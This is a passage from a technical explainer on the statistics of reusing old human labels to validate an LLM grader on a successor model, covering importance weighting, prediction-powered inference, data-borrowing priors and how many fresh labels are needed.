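Landesberg and Narayan also tested how well token-probability weights work on real responses, using a benchmark in which five systems answered the same 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. They started with 5,000 prompts and dropped 39 because token probabilities were missing or unreliable. GPT-5 replaced human judges and gave every response a reference score from 0 to 100. The grader was GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much.

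The researchers tried to estimate each system's average quality using only the base system's responses. They converted the grader's scores into predicted reference scores, weighted them, and checked how often the estimates ranked a pair of systems correctly. They repeated this 50 times for each combination of five sample sizes and five shares of labeled responses.

The raw weights put 38% of pairs in the right order, which is worse than chance. A few responses dominated the estimates, so the researchers stabilized the weights by replacing them with smoother ones based only on the grader's score. This raised the effective sample size above 80% of the responses for every system, but the new weights still put only 47% of pairs in the right order. The table shows the effective sample size as a share of the responses, along with a measure of overlap explained below.

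| System compared with the base (Llama 3.3 70B) | Raw effective sample size | After stabilization | Target-typicality coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, new random seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Same model, different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful system | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

For the larger model, nearly 5,000 reweighted responses provided about as much information as 35 unweighted ones. Even changing the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) had a similar effect.

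The weights for the copy of the base system should all have been 1, giving an effective sample size of 100%, but the raw figure was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this separate problem to unreliable token probabilities, caused, for example, by rounding or randomness in the hosting service. They can't say how much of the overall failure came from these errors and how much from poor overlap.

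Stabilization may also have removed the information needed for ranking. An effective sample size of 95% means the weights are nearly equal, so the estimate stays close to the base system's own average. When the researchers left out the unhelpful system, the stabilized estimates had a typical error of only 0.025, about the same as the method that ranked the systems best. The remaining systems were similar in quality, so the estimates could be close to the truth without ranking them correctly.

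Someone evaluating a successor model can usually avoid this problem by generating new responses, because only the human labels are expensive. In the same benchmark, the grader's unadjusted scores on each system's own responses ranked 91% of pairs correctly. Adjusting the scores with reference labels and response length raised this to 94%.

The benchmark is a limited guide to replacing a model. None of the five systems is a successor in the usual sense, since the larger Llama model came out before the base model. The benchmark also tests weights meant to replace the successor's outputs altogether, not whether weighting on length or topic improves an estimate of a grader's accuracy.

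### Why a large effective sample size is not enough

The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread over the old outputs. It can't account for kinds of outputs the predecessor never produced, because those have no weights. Landesberg and Narayan therefore derive a lower limit on the error of a weighted estimate from how often the predecessor produced outputs typical of the successor.

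Take any set of outputs that is common for the successor. Let α be the share of the successor's outputs in that set and β the share of the predecessor's. For the old outputs to represent the new ones, the weights in the set must average α ÷ β. If β is small, a few old outputs carry large weights, which magnify any noise in their labels. This gives the bound:

standard error ≥ σ × α ÷ √(β × n) × √(1 + mismatch)

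Here n is the number of old outputs, and σ is the smallest standard deviation of the label among the kinds of output in the set. The mismatch is zero if the two models' outputs are distributed the same way within the set, and grows as the distributions diverge. In the length example, with long outputs as the set, α is 0.70, β is 0.20 and σ is 0.43. The bound is 2.1 percentage points, just below the actual standard error of 2.2.

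To estimate β for full texts, Landesberg and Narayan use target-typicality coverage. They score how unlikely each response is under the new system, using the average log-probability of its tokens, and set a threshold that 90% of the new system's own responses fall below. Coverage is the share of the base system's responses that also fall below that threshold, so it would be 90% if the two systems were identical. They advise against relying on weighted old responses when coverage is below 70%. Only the copy of the base system passed this test.

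This measure captures only part of the problem. With coverage between 19% and 49%, α ÷ √β is between 1.3 and 2.1, but the researchers report that limited overlap inflates standard errors by a factor of 24 to 61. Most of that inflation must come from mismatch within the set. The bound also includes only noise in the label of a given output. If people always gave the same text the same label, σ would be zero for full texts and so would the bound, although the estimate could still vary a great deal.

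Better token probabilities would not solve the problem for long texts. In a simulation with exact weights, Landesberg and Narayan lengthened the text from 25 to 400 tokens. For medium and large differences between the models, coverage fell from above 80% to below 1%, and the typical error of the weighted estimate grew from about 0.02 to 0.5.

The simulated quality score depended only on the first token, plus random noise. Weighting on that token alone would have satisfied invariance at any output length, and including the other 399 tokens only made the weights more extreme. Evaluators of real outputs face the same trade-off without knowing which parts of an answer determine its label. Weights based on full texts may still work for short, constrained outputs, such as a choice between a few tools.

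If the new model produces kinds of output that are missing from the old data, the evaluator can limit the weighted estimate to the kinds that both models produce. People then need to label only the new kinds, such as solutions to long tasks that the old model never solved.

### Weighting the old corrections in PPI

The correction that PPI adds to the pass rate, the average difference between label and verdict, is known as the rectifier. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to covariate shift by weighting the labeled data. For an average score, the estimate is:

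successor's pass rate + weighted average of (old label − old verdict)

Suppose the grader in the length example wrongly rejects 3% of short outputs and wrongly passes 2%, so the correction for short outputs is +1 point. It wrongly rejects 5% of long outputs and wrongly passes 20%, so the correction for long outputs is −15 points. The unweighted average correction is −2.2 points because most old outputs are short. Weighted to match the successor's mix of lengths, the average is −10.2 points. If the successor's pass rate is 85%, ordinary PPI with the old labels estimates its accuracy at 83%, while the weighted version estimates 75%.

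The weighted version is right if, among outputs of the same length, the average gap between label and verdict is the same for both models. If the grader is accurate, errors in the weights matter less than they would if the labels themselves were weighted, because the gaps are small. But if the new model's outputs are better than the old model's at the same length, the estimate is still biased unless the verdicts rise by as much as the labels do.

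Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their version on census data, using age and sex to study income. They drew the unlabeled sample so that women were four times as likely as men to be included. The weighted method needed 177 labels to detect a relationship between age and income, compared with 282 for an analysis that used only the labeled data. The test was favorable because the researchers created the shift themselves, so they knew the exact weights and the relationship between the features and income was the same in both samples. An evaluator comparing two models has to estimate the weights and can't be sure that the relationship stays the same.

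### Doubly robust estimates

A doubly robust estimate replaces the grader's verdict with an outcome model, which predicts the human label from the features. The features can include the verdict. The formula has the same structure as weighted PPI:

average prediction on the successor's outputs + weighted average of (old label − old prediction)

Under invariance, the estimate is right in large samples if either the outcome model or the weights are right. If the outcome model is right, the differences in the second term average to zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the second term cancels the error in the outcome model's predictions.

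If the weights and the outcome model are both slightly wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of their errors. Suppose the outcome model's predictions are 10 points too low for long outputs, which make up 70% of the successor's outputs. The average prediction is then 7 points too low. Correct weights of 3.5 would add back all 7 points, while weights of 3.0 would add back 6, leaving an error of 1 point.

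The name can give a false sense of security, because neither part protects against a failure of invariance. Both the outcome model and the differences come from old labels. If the measured features are the same for both models, every weight is 1, and in the running example each method gives one of the wrong estimates from the third section:

| Method | What it protects against | Estimate (truth: 0.80) |
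|---|---|---|
| Weighted old labels | A changed mix of features, if the weights are right | 0.60 |
| Weighted PPI | The same, plus the part of an improvement that shows up in the verdicts | 0.74 |
| Doubly robust, with predictions based on the verdict | A changed mix of features, if either the weights or the predictions are right | 0.70 |

Landesberg and Narayan compared doubly robust estimates with a direct method that applies predictions to each system's own responses and uses no weights. When both used response length in their predictions, the doubly robust estimates ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly and the direct method 94.4%. With unstabilized weights, the doubly robust figure was 79%. They conclude that the weights added noise instead of information.

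This is weak evidence against doubly robust methods in general. The version in the benchmark weighted the differences between two fits of the same prediction model instead of the differences between reference labels and predictions, so the weights had little to correct. Landesberg and Narayan also cite a 2025 study by Guerdan and colleagues that applies doubly robust methods to language models grading in the role of people from particular demographic groups. That setting involves a different kind of shift from replacing the evaluated model.

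Adding response length to the predictions helped more than the weights did. In the direct method, it raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 91.8% to 94.4%, although the typical error in the scores rose slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026. An evaluator who knows that length affects the grader can therefore include it in the predictions for the successor's outputs without calculating importance weights. The predictions still rely on invariance, and they extrapolate from very few labels at lengths the predecessor rarely produced.

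## How can old labels be combined with a few fresh ones?

The safest way to combine old and fresh labels is to use the old ones to improve the grader's predictions and the fresh ones to correct the remaining errors. This estimate is unbiased even if the grader behaves quite differently on the new model, but the old labels add only a little precision. Averaging an old estimate with a fresh one can add much more precision, but it can also produce confidence intervals that usually miss the true score. With 100 fresh labels, an evaluator can rarely tell which will happen.

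### PPI with fresh labels only

Suppose people label 100 random outputs from the successor in the running example, about 20 hours of work at the rate that Peng and colleagues report. The share of correct outputs estimates the successor's accuracy with a standard error of 0.040, or a margin of error of 7.8 percentage points. PPI improves on this by adding the rectifier, measured on the fresh labels, to the grader's pass rate on the other outputs:

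estimate = pass rate on unlabeled outputs + average of (label − verdict) on fresh labeled outputs

The estimate is unbiased because, over repeated samples, the first term averages the successor's long-run pass rate and the second averages the true accuracy minus that pass rate. The pass rates cancel, leaving the true accuracy. This holds however much the grader's error rates have changed, since the argument doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. It requires only that the labeled outputs are a random sample of the successor's outputs and that the same grader marks both sets.

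The precision does depend on the grader. With n fresh labels and N unlabeled outputs:

variance = variance of (label − verdict) ÷ n + variance of the verdict ÷ N

In the running example, the grader wrongly rejects 8% of the successor's outputs and wrongly passes 4%. The difference between label and verdict therefore has a variance of 0.118, and the standard error is 0.034 when there are very many verdicts.

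A poor grader can make this basic version less precise than the labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve the problem with the adjustable multiplier described in the fourth section, here called λ:

estimate = share correct among fresh labels + λ × (pass rate on unlabeled outputs − pass rate on labeled outputs)

A λ of 0 ignores the grader, and a λ of 1 gives basic PPI. The term in brackets is the difference between the grader's pass rates on the labeled sample and on all outputs. Suppose that, of 100 labeled outputs, 83 are correct and the grader passes 80, while it passes 76% of all outputs. The sample probably contains slightly too many good outputs, so the estimate should come down. With many verdicts, the best λ is the covariance of label and verdict divided by the variance of the verdict. Here that is 0.112 ÷ 0.182 = 0.61, which lowers the estimate from 0.83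 to about 0.805.

The table shows the standard errors for the unchanged grader and for one whose specificity has dropped to 0.60.

| Method, with 100 fresh labels | Specificity still 0.80 | Specificity now 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Basic PPI | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.030 | 0.035 |

After the drop in specificity, basic PPI is no better than ignoring the grader, while PPI++ is still slightly better. All six estimates are unbiased.

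In practice, PPI++ calculates λ from the same fresh labels, which introduces a small bias that disappears as the sample grows. Chen and colleagues show that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible in large samples without further assumptions. An evaluator who wants a standard error below 0.030 from 100 labels therefore needs information beyond the verdicts, such as the old labels.

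### Recalibrating the grader on old labels

The evaluator can use the old labels to train a recalibrated grader, which takes the verdict and any other measured features of an output and predicts the chance that the output is correct. The estimate then has the same form as before:

estimate = average prediction on the successor's outputs + average of (label − prediction) on fresh labeled outputs

If the verdict is the only feature, the predictions are the old predictive values from the third section. Those predictions are 10 points too low, and the fresh labels correct this.

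The average prediction cancels just as p did, so the estimate is unbiased for any recalibration. A bad recalibration makes the estimate less precise, because the estimate's variance is the variance of (label − prediction) divided by the number of fresh labels.

| Predictions | Average prediction (truth: 0.80) | Standard error after correction with 100 fresh labels |
|---|---|---|
| The raw verdict | 0.76 | 0.034 |
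| Old predictive values | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| Old predictive values for each level of task difficulty | 0.69 | 0.029 |
| Old predictive values, swapped by mistake | 0.33 | 0.064 |

The third row assumes that half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. The predecessor gets 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, and the successor 95% and 65%. The old predictions are too low for both kinds of task, but they still help because they correctly rank easy tasks above hard ones. In the last row, a programming error has assigned 0.16 to passed outputs and 0.87 to rejected ones. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is much less precise than an estimate from the labels alone. Applying the PPI++ multiplier to the predictions would limit this loss of precision, because a multiplier of 0 gives the labels-only estimate.

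With only a pass-or-fail verdict, recalibration amounts to choosing λ from the old labels instead of the fresh ones. The old labels give a λ of 0.71, close to the best value of 0.61, so almost no precision is lost. If specificity has dropped to 0.60, the old λ gives a standard error of 0.036 instead of 0.035. The old labels are therefore useful for setting λ when there are too few fresh ones to estimate it well. Larger gains require other features, such as task type, length or a numerical score.

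The proof's one condition, which Angelopoulos and colleagues state for PPI in general, is that the prediction rule must be independent of the labeled data used for the correction. Suppose the evaluator adds the 100 fresh labels to the training data and the recalibrated grader memorizes them. Its predictions then match those labels perfectly, so the rectifier is zero and appears to have no uncertainty. If the grader predicts an average of 0.70 on the other outputs, the evaluator will report 0.70 with a very narrow interval. Rewriting the grading prompt after reading the fresh labels also breaks the condition, though less obviously.

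Cross-fitting lets the evaluator use the fresh labels both to train the predictor and to correct its predictions. The evaluator divides the 100 fresh labels into five groups of 20, trains on the old labels plus four of the groups, and computes the rectifier on the fifth. The evaluator repeats this for each group and averages the five estimates, so it never corrects predictions with labels used to train the predictor that made them. With 1,000 old labels in the training set, though, adding 80 fresh ones will often change the predictions very little.

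The interval has to include the uncertainty in the correction. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, 95% intervals computed from the grader's uncorrected scores missed the true average in all 50 runs. Intervals that corrected the bias and included uncertainty in the relationship between scores and reference labels contained the true average about 95% of the time. When only 5% of responses had reference labels, uncertainty in that relationship accounted for about 90% of the total variance, so collecting more grader scores would have narrowed the interval very little.

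### How much weight should the old estimate get?

Recalibration uses old labels without trusting them. Borrowing trusts them partly, by averaging two estimates of the successor's accuracy: a fresh one from PPI++, and an old one carried over from the predecessor with the error-rate correction. If the old estimate has weight w, then:

combined estimate = (1 − w) × fresh estimate + w × old estimate

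The fresh estimate has some variance and no bias. The old estimate has its own variance, plus a bias if the grader's error rates have changed. If the random errors in the two estimates are independent, the mean squared error of the combination is:

(1 − w)² × fresh variance + w² × (old variance + bias²)

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = fresh variance ÷ (fresh variance + old variance + bias²)

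The table applies this to the running example, with 1,000 old labels, 100 fresh ones and unlimited grader verdicts. Typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points.

| | Error rates unchanged | Specificity falls to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of the old estimate | 0 | 5.7 |
| Typical error of the fresh estimate | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Typical error of the old estimate | 1.5 | 5.9 |
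| Best weight on the old estimate | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Typical error at the best weight | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Typical error if the weight is 0.80 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

When the error rates are unchanged, borrowing from the old labels cuts the error of the fresh estimate by more than half, an improvement that would otherwise take several hundred additional labels. After the drop in specificity, even the ideal weight helps only slightly, and a weight of 0.80 is worse than ignoring the old labels.

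The formula depends on the bias of the old estimate, which the evaluator can learn only from the fresh labels. The natural estimate of that bias is the old estimate minus the fresh one, and subtracting it from the old estimate just gives back the fresh one. If the fresh labels measured the bias precisely, they would also measure the accuracy precisely, and the evaluator wouldn't need the old labels.

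With 100 fresh labels, the estimated bias has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is larger than the bias itself. Using the square of this estimate in the formula overstates the bias, because random error adds to the square. If nothing has changed, the squared estimate is on average as large as the two variances combined, and a value of that size gives the old estimate a weight of 0.40 instead of 0.80. The evaluator can subtract the expected contribution of random error and treat negative results as zero. But after the drop in specificity, an evaluator using this rule would find no bias in about 30% of samples, and in those samples would give the biased old estimate a weight of 0.83. Zhang and Rothenhäusler cite a similar 2018 method by Estes, Mukherjee and Taylor that uses the data to balance precision and bias.

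### Borrowing rules from clinical trials

Medical statisticians have long faced this problem. A clinical trial with few control patients can borrow data on patients from earlier trials if those patients are comparable. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) traces the approach to a 1976 framework by Stuart Pocock. It names exchangeability as the central assumption, meaning that patients with the same measured characteristics have outcomes generated in the same way in both datasets. Applied to graders, this is an invariance assumption.

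Three common rules differ in how they respond when old and new data disagree.

**Test-then-pool** checks whether the old and fresh estimates differ significantly. If they do, the evaluator discards the old estimate. Otherwise, the evaluator combines the two as though there were no bias.

**A power prior** raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. At a power of 0.1, 1,000 old labels count as much as 100 would. A power of 1 gives old and new labels equal weight, and a power of 0 discards the old ones. The evaluator can fix the power in advance or let the data influence it.

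**A robust mixture prior** assigns a probability to each of two possibilities, for example a 50% chance that the old estimate applies to the new model and a 50% chance that it is irrelevant. The fresh data update these probabilities. The further the fresh estimate is from the old one, the more the result relies on the fresh data.

The next table shows how these rules would perform in the running example. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals, over many repetitions, that would contain the true accuracy. The calculations assume that both estimates are normally distributed with known variances. Under the mixture prior's second possibility, every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

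| Rule | Average margin of error if nothing changed (points) | Coverage if nothing changed | Coverage if specificity falls to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels only | 5.9 | 95% | 95% |
| Full pooling | 2.6 | 95% | 8% |
| Power prior, power 0.5 | 3.4 | 98% | 38% |
| Power prior, power 0.1 | 5.0 | 98% | 94% |
| Test-then-pool | 2.8 | 92% | 35% |
| Robust mixture prior | 3.8 | 97% | 79% |

Test-then-pool does badly here because the test misses the bias about two thirds of the time, and the evaluator then reports a narrow interval around a biased estimate. A larger bias of 15 points would cause less trouble because the test would detect it in 98% of samples. The rule is most dangerous for moderate shifts, which are large enough to make the interval misleading but too small to detect reliably with 100 labels.

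The mixture prior has the same weakness in a milder form. If the fresh estimate is exactly right at 0.80 and the old one is 0.857, the chance assigned to the old estimate is still 77%. The interval, about 0.76 to 0.875, is lopsided but contains the true value. A fixed power stays the same however much the old and fresh estimates disagree, and a power of 0.1 is safe here only because it borrows so little from the old labels. With a large enough bias, its coverage would also fall sharply.

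Evaluators can compare several rules on their own data by following *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the common borrowing priors with worked examples and public code. They should repeat calculations like those in the table with their own grader and sample sizes, because the size of a harmful shift depends on both.

### Borrowing with guaranteed coverage

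An evaluator can use old information and still keep 95% coverage, but the possible gain is much smaller. *FAB-PPI* (Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) puts a prior on the rectifier. The prior describes which values the evaluator considers likely before seeing any labels. The method then builds the interval that is shortest on average under this prior, among those with correct coverage whatever the true rectifier is. A wrong prior makes the interval longer but doesn't affect its coverage, at least in samples large enough for the normal approximation.

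Their recommended prior, the horseshoe, has a sharp peak at zero because they expect the predictions to usually be good. It also has heavy tails, so when the observed rectifier is far from zero, the method goes back to the standard PPI interval instead of pulling the estimate toward the prior.

The evaluator could center the prior's peak on the rectifier that the old labels predict. Cortinovis and Caron don't try this, but their coverage result holds for any prior chosen without using the fresh labels. In the running example, the right center is +0.04, the corrected accuracy minus the new pass rate, rather than the predecessor's own rectifier of −0.02.

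For a normally distributed estimate, a 95% interval guaranteed to have correct coverage whatever the true value is can be at most 15% shorter on average than the standard one, even if the prior is exactly right. In the running example, the margin of error would fall from 5.9 points to 5.0 at best, compared with 2.6 under full pooling. Getting most of the possible precision from borrowing therefore requires accepting an interval that will lose its correct coverage if the old labels are misleading.

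Cortinovis and Caron note that the intervals in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) lack this kind of coverage guarantee, and that the method performed about as well as ordinary PPI in experiments. Survey research offers a closer parallel to borrowing from old labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes how statisticians use surveys without random sampling to build predictions or priors for a random sample. The old labels would correspond to the nonrandom surveys and the fresh labels to the random sample.

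### Learning from several earlier models

An evaluator who has validated the same grader on several earlier models can see how much its error rates vary between them. A hierarchical statistical model treats the grader's error rates on each model as draws from a common population and estimates that population's average and spread. The smaller the spread, the more the evaluator can trust the average for the next model.

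Suppose the grader's specificity on five earlier models was 0.86, 0.80, 0.75, 0.82 and 0.77, each measured on 400 incorrect outputs. The average is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.043. Sampling error of about 0.02 in each figure explains part of that spread, so the true standard deviation between models is about 0.038. Before seeing any fresh labels, the evaluator would expect the next model's specificity to be roughly between 0.72 and 0.88. This range reflects the uncertainty better than assuming exactly 0.80, and it is based on measured differences between models rather than a power chosen by judgment.

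Fresh labels then update that expectation slowly. If the 100 fresh labels include 20 incorrect outputs and the grader catches 12 of them, the fresh estimate of specificity is 0.60. With so few cases, the hierarchical model's estimate moves only from 0.80 to 0.76. If the true specificity is 0.60, correcting a pass rate of 80% with a specificity of 0.76 gives an accuracy of about 85%, which is still 5 points too high.

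A 95% hierarchical interval has 95% coverage on average over models from the population, so its coverage is higher for a typical successor and lower for an unusual one. In this example, the interval for specificity would contain the true value only about 60% of the time for a model whose specificity is two standard deviations below average. Evaluators are often most interested in unusual models like this, because a new training method or a jump in ability makes a successor unusual.

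A basic hierarchical model treats the five specificity figures as interchangeable, so it doesn't account for the order of the models. *Variation in Verification* found that specificity fell as the models being graded improved. If it has been falling with each release, the evaluator should model the trend, for example by letting specificity depend on the graded model's accuracy, but this requires more earlier models than most evaluators have. Even without a trend, two earlier models provide almost no information about the spread, because a 95% range based on two values extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the average, compared with 2.8 for five.

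Evaluators should also report where the borrowed information came from. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) reviews methods that borrow from several earlier trials and compares them in two case studies. Methods that estimated similar treatment effects could differ in how much they borrowed overall and from which trials. The review recommends reporting both, along with a clinical judgment of how relevant each trial is. When validating a grader, a result that depends mainly on labels for the immediate predecessor's outputs is easier to defend than one that depends on labels for a much weaker model from years earlier.

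### Multi-source PPI

The methods for several earlier models use those models' labels or error rates directly. In *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference*, Li, Jiang and Zhang (2026) instead use several sources without trusting any of them, as in recalibration with a fresh rectifier. Each source supplies unlabeled inputs and a pretrained prediction rule, and all the labels in the final calculation come from the target population.

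To estimate an average, the method first makes a separate PPI estimate from each source:

estimate from source s = average prediction on that source's inputs + average of (label − prediction) on the target's labeled data

It then takes a weighted average of these estimates and the one from the target labels alone. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The algorithm starts with equal weights, then repeatedly calculates the estimate and its variance and chooses the weights that minimize the variance, until the result stops changing. PPI++ is nearly the special case with one source, whose weight corresponds to λ.

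The simplest version assumes that all sources have the same distribution of inputs and labels as the target. A second version allows covariate shift and applies importance weights to each source's inputs. A third assumes that some transformation maps each source's inputs onto the target's, so that matching inputs have the same distribution of labels. When a version's conditions hold, its intervals have the right coverage in large samples.

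An evaluator can avoid most of these assumptions when estimating a new AI model's average score. The evaluator can easily generate more outputs from the new model, train one recalibrated grader per earlier model, and apply all the graders to those outputs. This removes the need for importance weights. Even if the relationship between features and labels differs between models, the rectifier estimated from the fresh labels removes the bias, and the algorithm gives less weight to graders whose predictions have become poor.

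Li and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 5,000 target labels and three sources of 10,000 to 30,000 inputs. The table shows the estimated variance (on a common scale) and coverage for the average outcome when the true relationship was linear.

| Method | Variance, same distribution | Variance, covariate shift | Coverage, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels only | 3.08 | 3.08 | 94.4% |
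| Basic PPI with the third source | 1.35 | 26.08 | 93.7% |
| Best single-source PPI++ | 1.30 | 1.98 | 95.4% |
| Equal weights on target and sources | 1.25 | 3.16 | 95.7% |
| Multi-source PPI | 1.16 | 1.73 | 95.6% |

The third source was the most useful when all the distributions matched, because it was the largest. Under covariate shift it was the least useful, because its inputs were furthest from the target's and needed extreme weights. Multi-source PPI reduced the third source's weight from 46% to 5%. Averaging everything gave a slightly larger variance than using the target labels alone, so the benefit came from weighting the sources well.

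The researchers also estimated how many Americans aged 40 to 59 have high body fat. They had accurate scans for 529 men and 584 women, and three large health surveys with no scans. They used published equations to predict body fat from age and body mass index. Using all three surveys reduced the variance by 24% for men and 32% for women compared with the scans alone. But this lowered the variance by only about 3% more than using PPI++ with the best single survey.

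None of these experiments evaluated AI models, and all of them used at least 500 target labels, compared with 100 in the running example. Choosing several weights from only 100 labels could make the interval too narrow, because the algorithm may pick a combination that looks precise only in that sample. It would be safer to combine the earlier models' predictions using the old labels, fix that combination, and save the fresh labels for the rectifier.

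## How many fresh labels are needed, and which outputs should be labeled?

In the running example, measuring the successor's accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 fresh labels without the grader and about 140 with it. A grader seldom cuts the number of labels by much more than half, and it saves less as the evaluated model approaches a perfect score. Evaluators can save more by choosing which outputs to label, but labeling only the outputs that the grader rejects reveals little about the mistakes it misses.

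### From correlation to savings

A grader saves labels to the extent that its verdicts predict the human labels. The squared correlation ρ² measures this as the share of the variation in the labels that the verdicts account for. For pass-or-fail verdicts, with a as the true accuracy and p as the pass rate:

ρ² = J² × a(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − p)]

In the running example, this is 0.49 × 0.16 ÷ 0.182 = 0.43.

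With n fresh labels and no grader, the variance of the estimated accuracy is a(1 − a) ÷ n. With very many grader verdicts, PPI++ removes the variance they explain, leaving a(1 − a)(1 − ρ²) ÷ n. The grader therefore increases the effective number of labels by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²). Here the factor is 1.75, so 100 labels plus the grader are as precise as 175 labels alone. If specificity has dropped to 0.60, ρ² is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33.

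Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat this factor if it uses only labels and verdicts on a random sample of outputs, plus verdicts on other outputs. The factor is smaller when the number of verdicts is limited. For 100 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled outputs, it is 1.64 instead of 1.75.

The factor also depends on the evaluated model. The table keeps the grader's sensitivity at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.80.

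| True accuracy of the evaluated model | ρ² | Labels alone that match 100 labels plus the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (the predecessor) | 0.50 | 200 |
| 0.80 (the successor) | 0.43 | 175 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 125 |

When a model is right 95% of the time, most of the grader's rejections are false alarms (95 of the 135 rejections in 1,000 outputs), so a rejection predicts the human label less well. An evaluator who assumes the grader will save as many labels as it did on the previous model will therefore collect too few, even if the grader's error rates haven't changed.

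High agreement with people doesn't guarantee any savings. Suppose a grader passes 90% of outputs at random, and the model is right 90% of the time. The grader would agree with human labels on about 82% of outputs, and its pass rate would equal the model's true accuracy. But its verdicts carry no information about which outputs are right, so the factor is 1. The evaluator can't rely on the pass rate either, because only human labels could show that it is correct.

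### The factor-two limit

Dorner and colleagues show that the factor can't exceed two if the grader agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The result applies to pass-or-fail labels and verdicts. Its conditions describe a frontier model on tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

For example, suppose the model is right 80% of the time and the grader agrees with people on 80% of its outputs. The most useful grader with this agreement rate never passes a wrong answer but rejects a quarter of the correct ones. It passes 60% of the outputs, and the evaluator can learn from a few labels that nearly all of these are correct. Half of the remaining 40% are also correct, but the grader's verdict doesn't help identify which ones. The variance per label falls from 0.16 to 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, a factor of 1.6. The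 proof implies that under these conditions the factor is at most twice the model's accuracy, so it approaches the limit of two only for a nearly perfect model.

The limit can be much lower. The factor is at most 1.125 when questions have two possible answers and the model is right wherever the grader's own answer is right, as in the earlier five-question example.

The running example doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because the grader agrees with people on 88% of the successor's outputs and the successor is right on only 80%. A looser version of the theorem covers this case. The grader makes 0.6 times as many errors as the successor (12% against 20%), so the limit is 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3. The actual factor, 1.75, is well below that.

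In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot prompts with expert judgments, the factor exceeded two only when leading models graded a far weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Replacing pass-or-fail verdicts with the grader's probabilities helped, but the factor stayed below two for models stronger than the grader or only slightly weaker. Dorner and colleagues report that earlier studies of PPI rarely found gains above 50%.

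### What the limit leaves open

When checking is much easier than answering, a grader can be right far more often than the model, and the limit no longer applies. Reference answers and program tests can give a grader this advantage, subject to the caveats described earlier. An evaluator with plenty of old labels could also train a specialized grader. The theorem assumes that people label a random sample, so choosing outputs more carefully could save more labels.

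The largest possible savings come from assuming that the grader's error rates on the old model still hold on the successor. The theorem's limit does not apply under this assumption, because it covers only methods that are unbiased whatever the successor's error rates are, and those methods have to learn the rates from fresh labels. Under this assumption, 1,000 old labels and unlimited verdicts in the running example give an estimate as precise as 700 fresh labels would, with no fresh labels. But the estimate can be badly biased if the error rates have changed.

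### Planning the number of labels

For a 95% margin of error, the number of random labels is:

labels = (1.96 ÷ margin)² × a(1 − a) × (1 − ρ²)

The table applies this to the running example, with unlimited verdicts.

| Margin of error | Labels alone | Labels plus the grader | Labels plus the grader, if specificity is now 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 61 | 35 | 46 |
| 5 points | 246 | 140 | 184 |
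| 3 points | 683 | 389 | 512 |
| 2 points | 1,537 | 876 | 1,152 |

At 12 minutes per label, labeling enough outputs for a margin of 5 points takes about 49 hours without the grader and 28 hours with it. The evaluator doesn't know a or ρ² in advance, so it is sensible to make a first guess from the old error rates and allow for a weaker grader, as in the last column.

Reliably detecting a difference takes more labels than getting the margin of error down to that size. Suppose a model must score clearly above 75% before release and its true accuracy is 80%. With 140 labels and the grader, the interval would exclude 75% only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 286 labels with the grader, or 502 without it.

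If evaluators want to measure the improvement over the predecessor, the old labels help without any assumption about the grader, because they measure the predecessor's own score. That score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 3.0 for the successor's score from 100 fresh labels and the grader. If the two samples are independent, the margin of error on the improvement is 6.7 points, mostly from the successor's score. Evaluators can also tune PPI++ to each comparison instead of each score, but Dorner and colleagues warn that the resulting comparisons may not form a consistent ranking.

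*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a framework for finding how many human labels are needed to reach a target precision when language models supply additional ratings. It still treats expert ratings as the standard in areas such as safety and mental health, where evaluation involves normative judgment. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives simpler rules, including collecting at least 30 randomly chosen human labels per condition and not using a grader whose ρ² is below 0.2. It also recommends tuning the grader on separate data.

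The ρ² cutoff of 0.2 is reasonable, because at that level the grader adds the equivalent of 25 labels to every 100. But 30 labels are too few to tell reliably whether a grader meets it. If the true ρ² is 0.43, an estimate from 30 labels could easily fall between about 0.15 and 0.7. The margin of error on the successor's accuracy would also be about 11 points, so 30 is better treated as a minimum for the statistical method than as a target.

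### When human labels alone are better

The error-rate correction can use fresh labels too, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from the successor's own outputs. Lee and colleagues compared it with simply reporting the share of labeled outputs that are correct. With many labels and unlimited verdicts, the correction is more precise only if:

a(1 − a) ≥ [(1 − a) × specificity × (1 − specificity) + a × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)] ÷ J²

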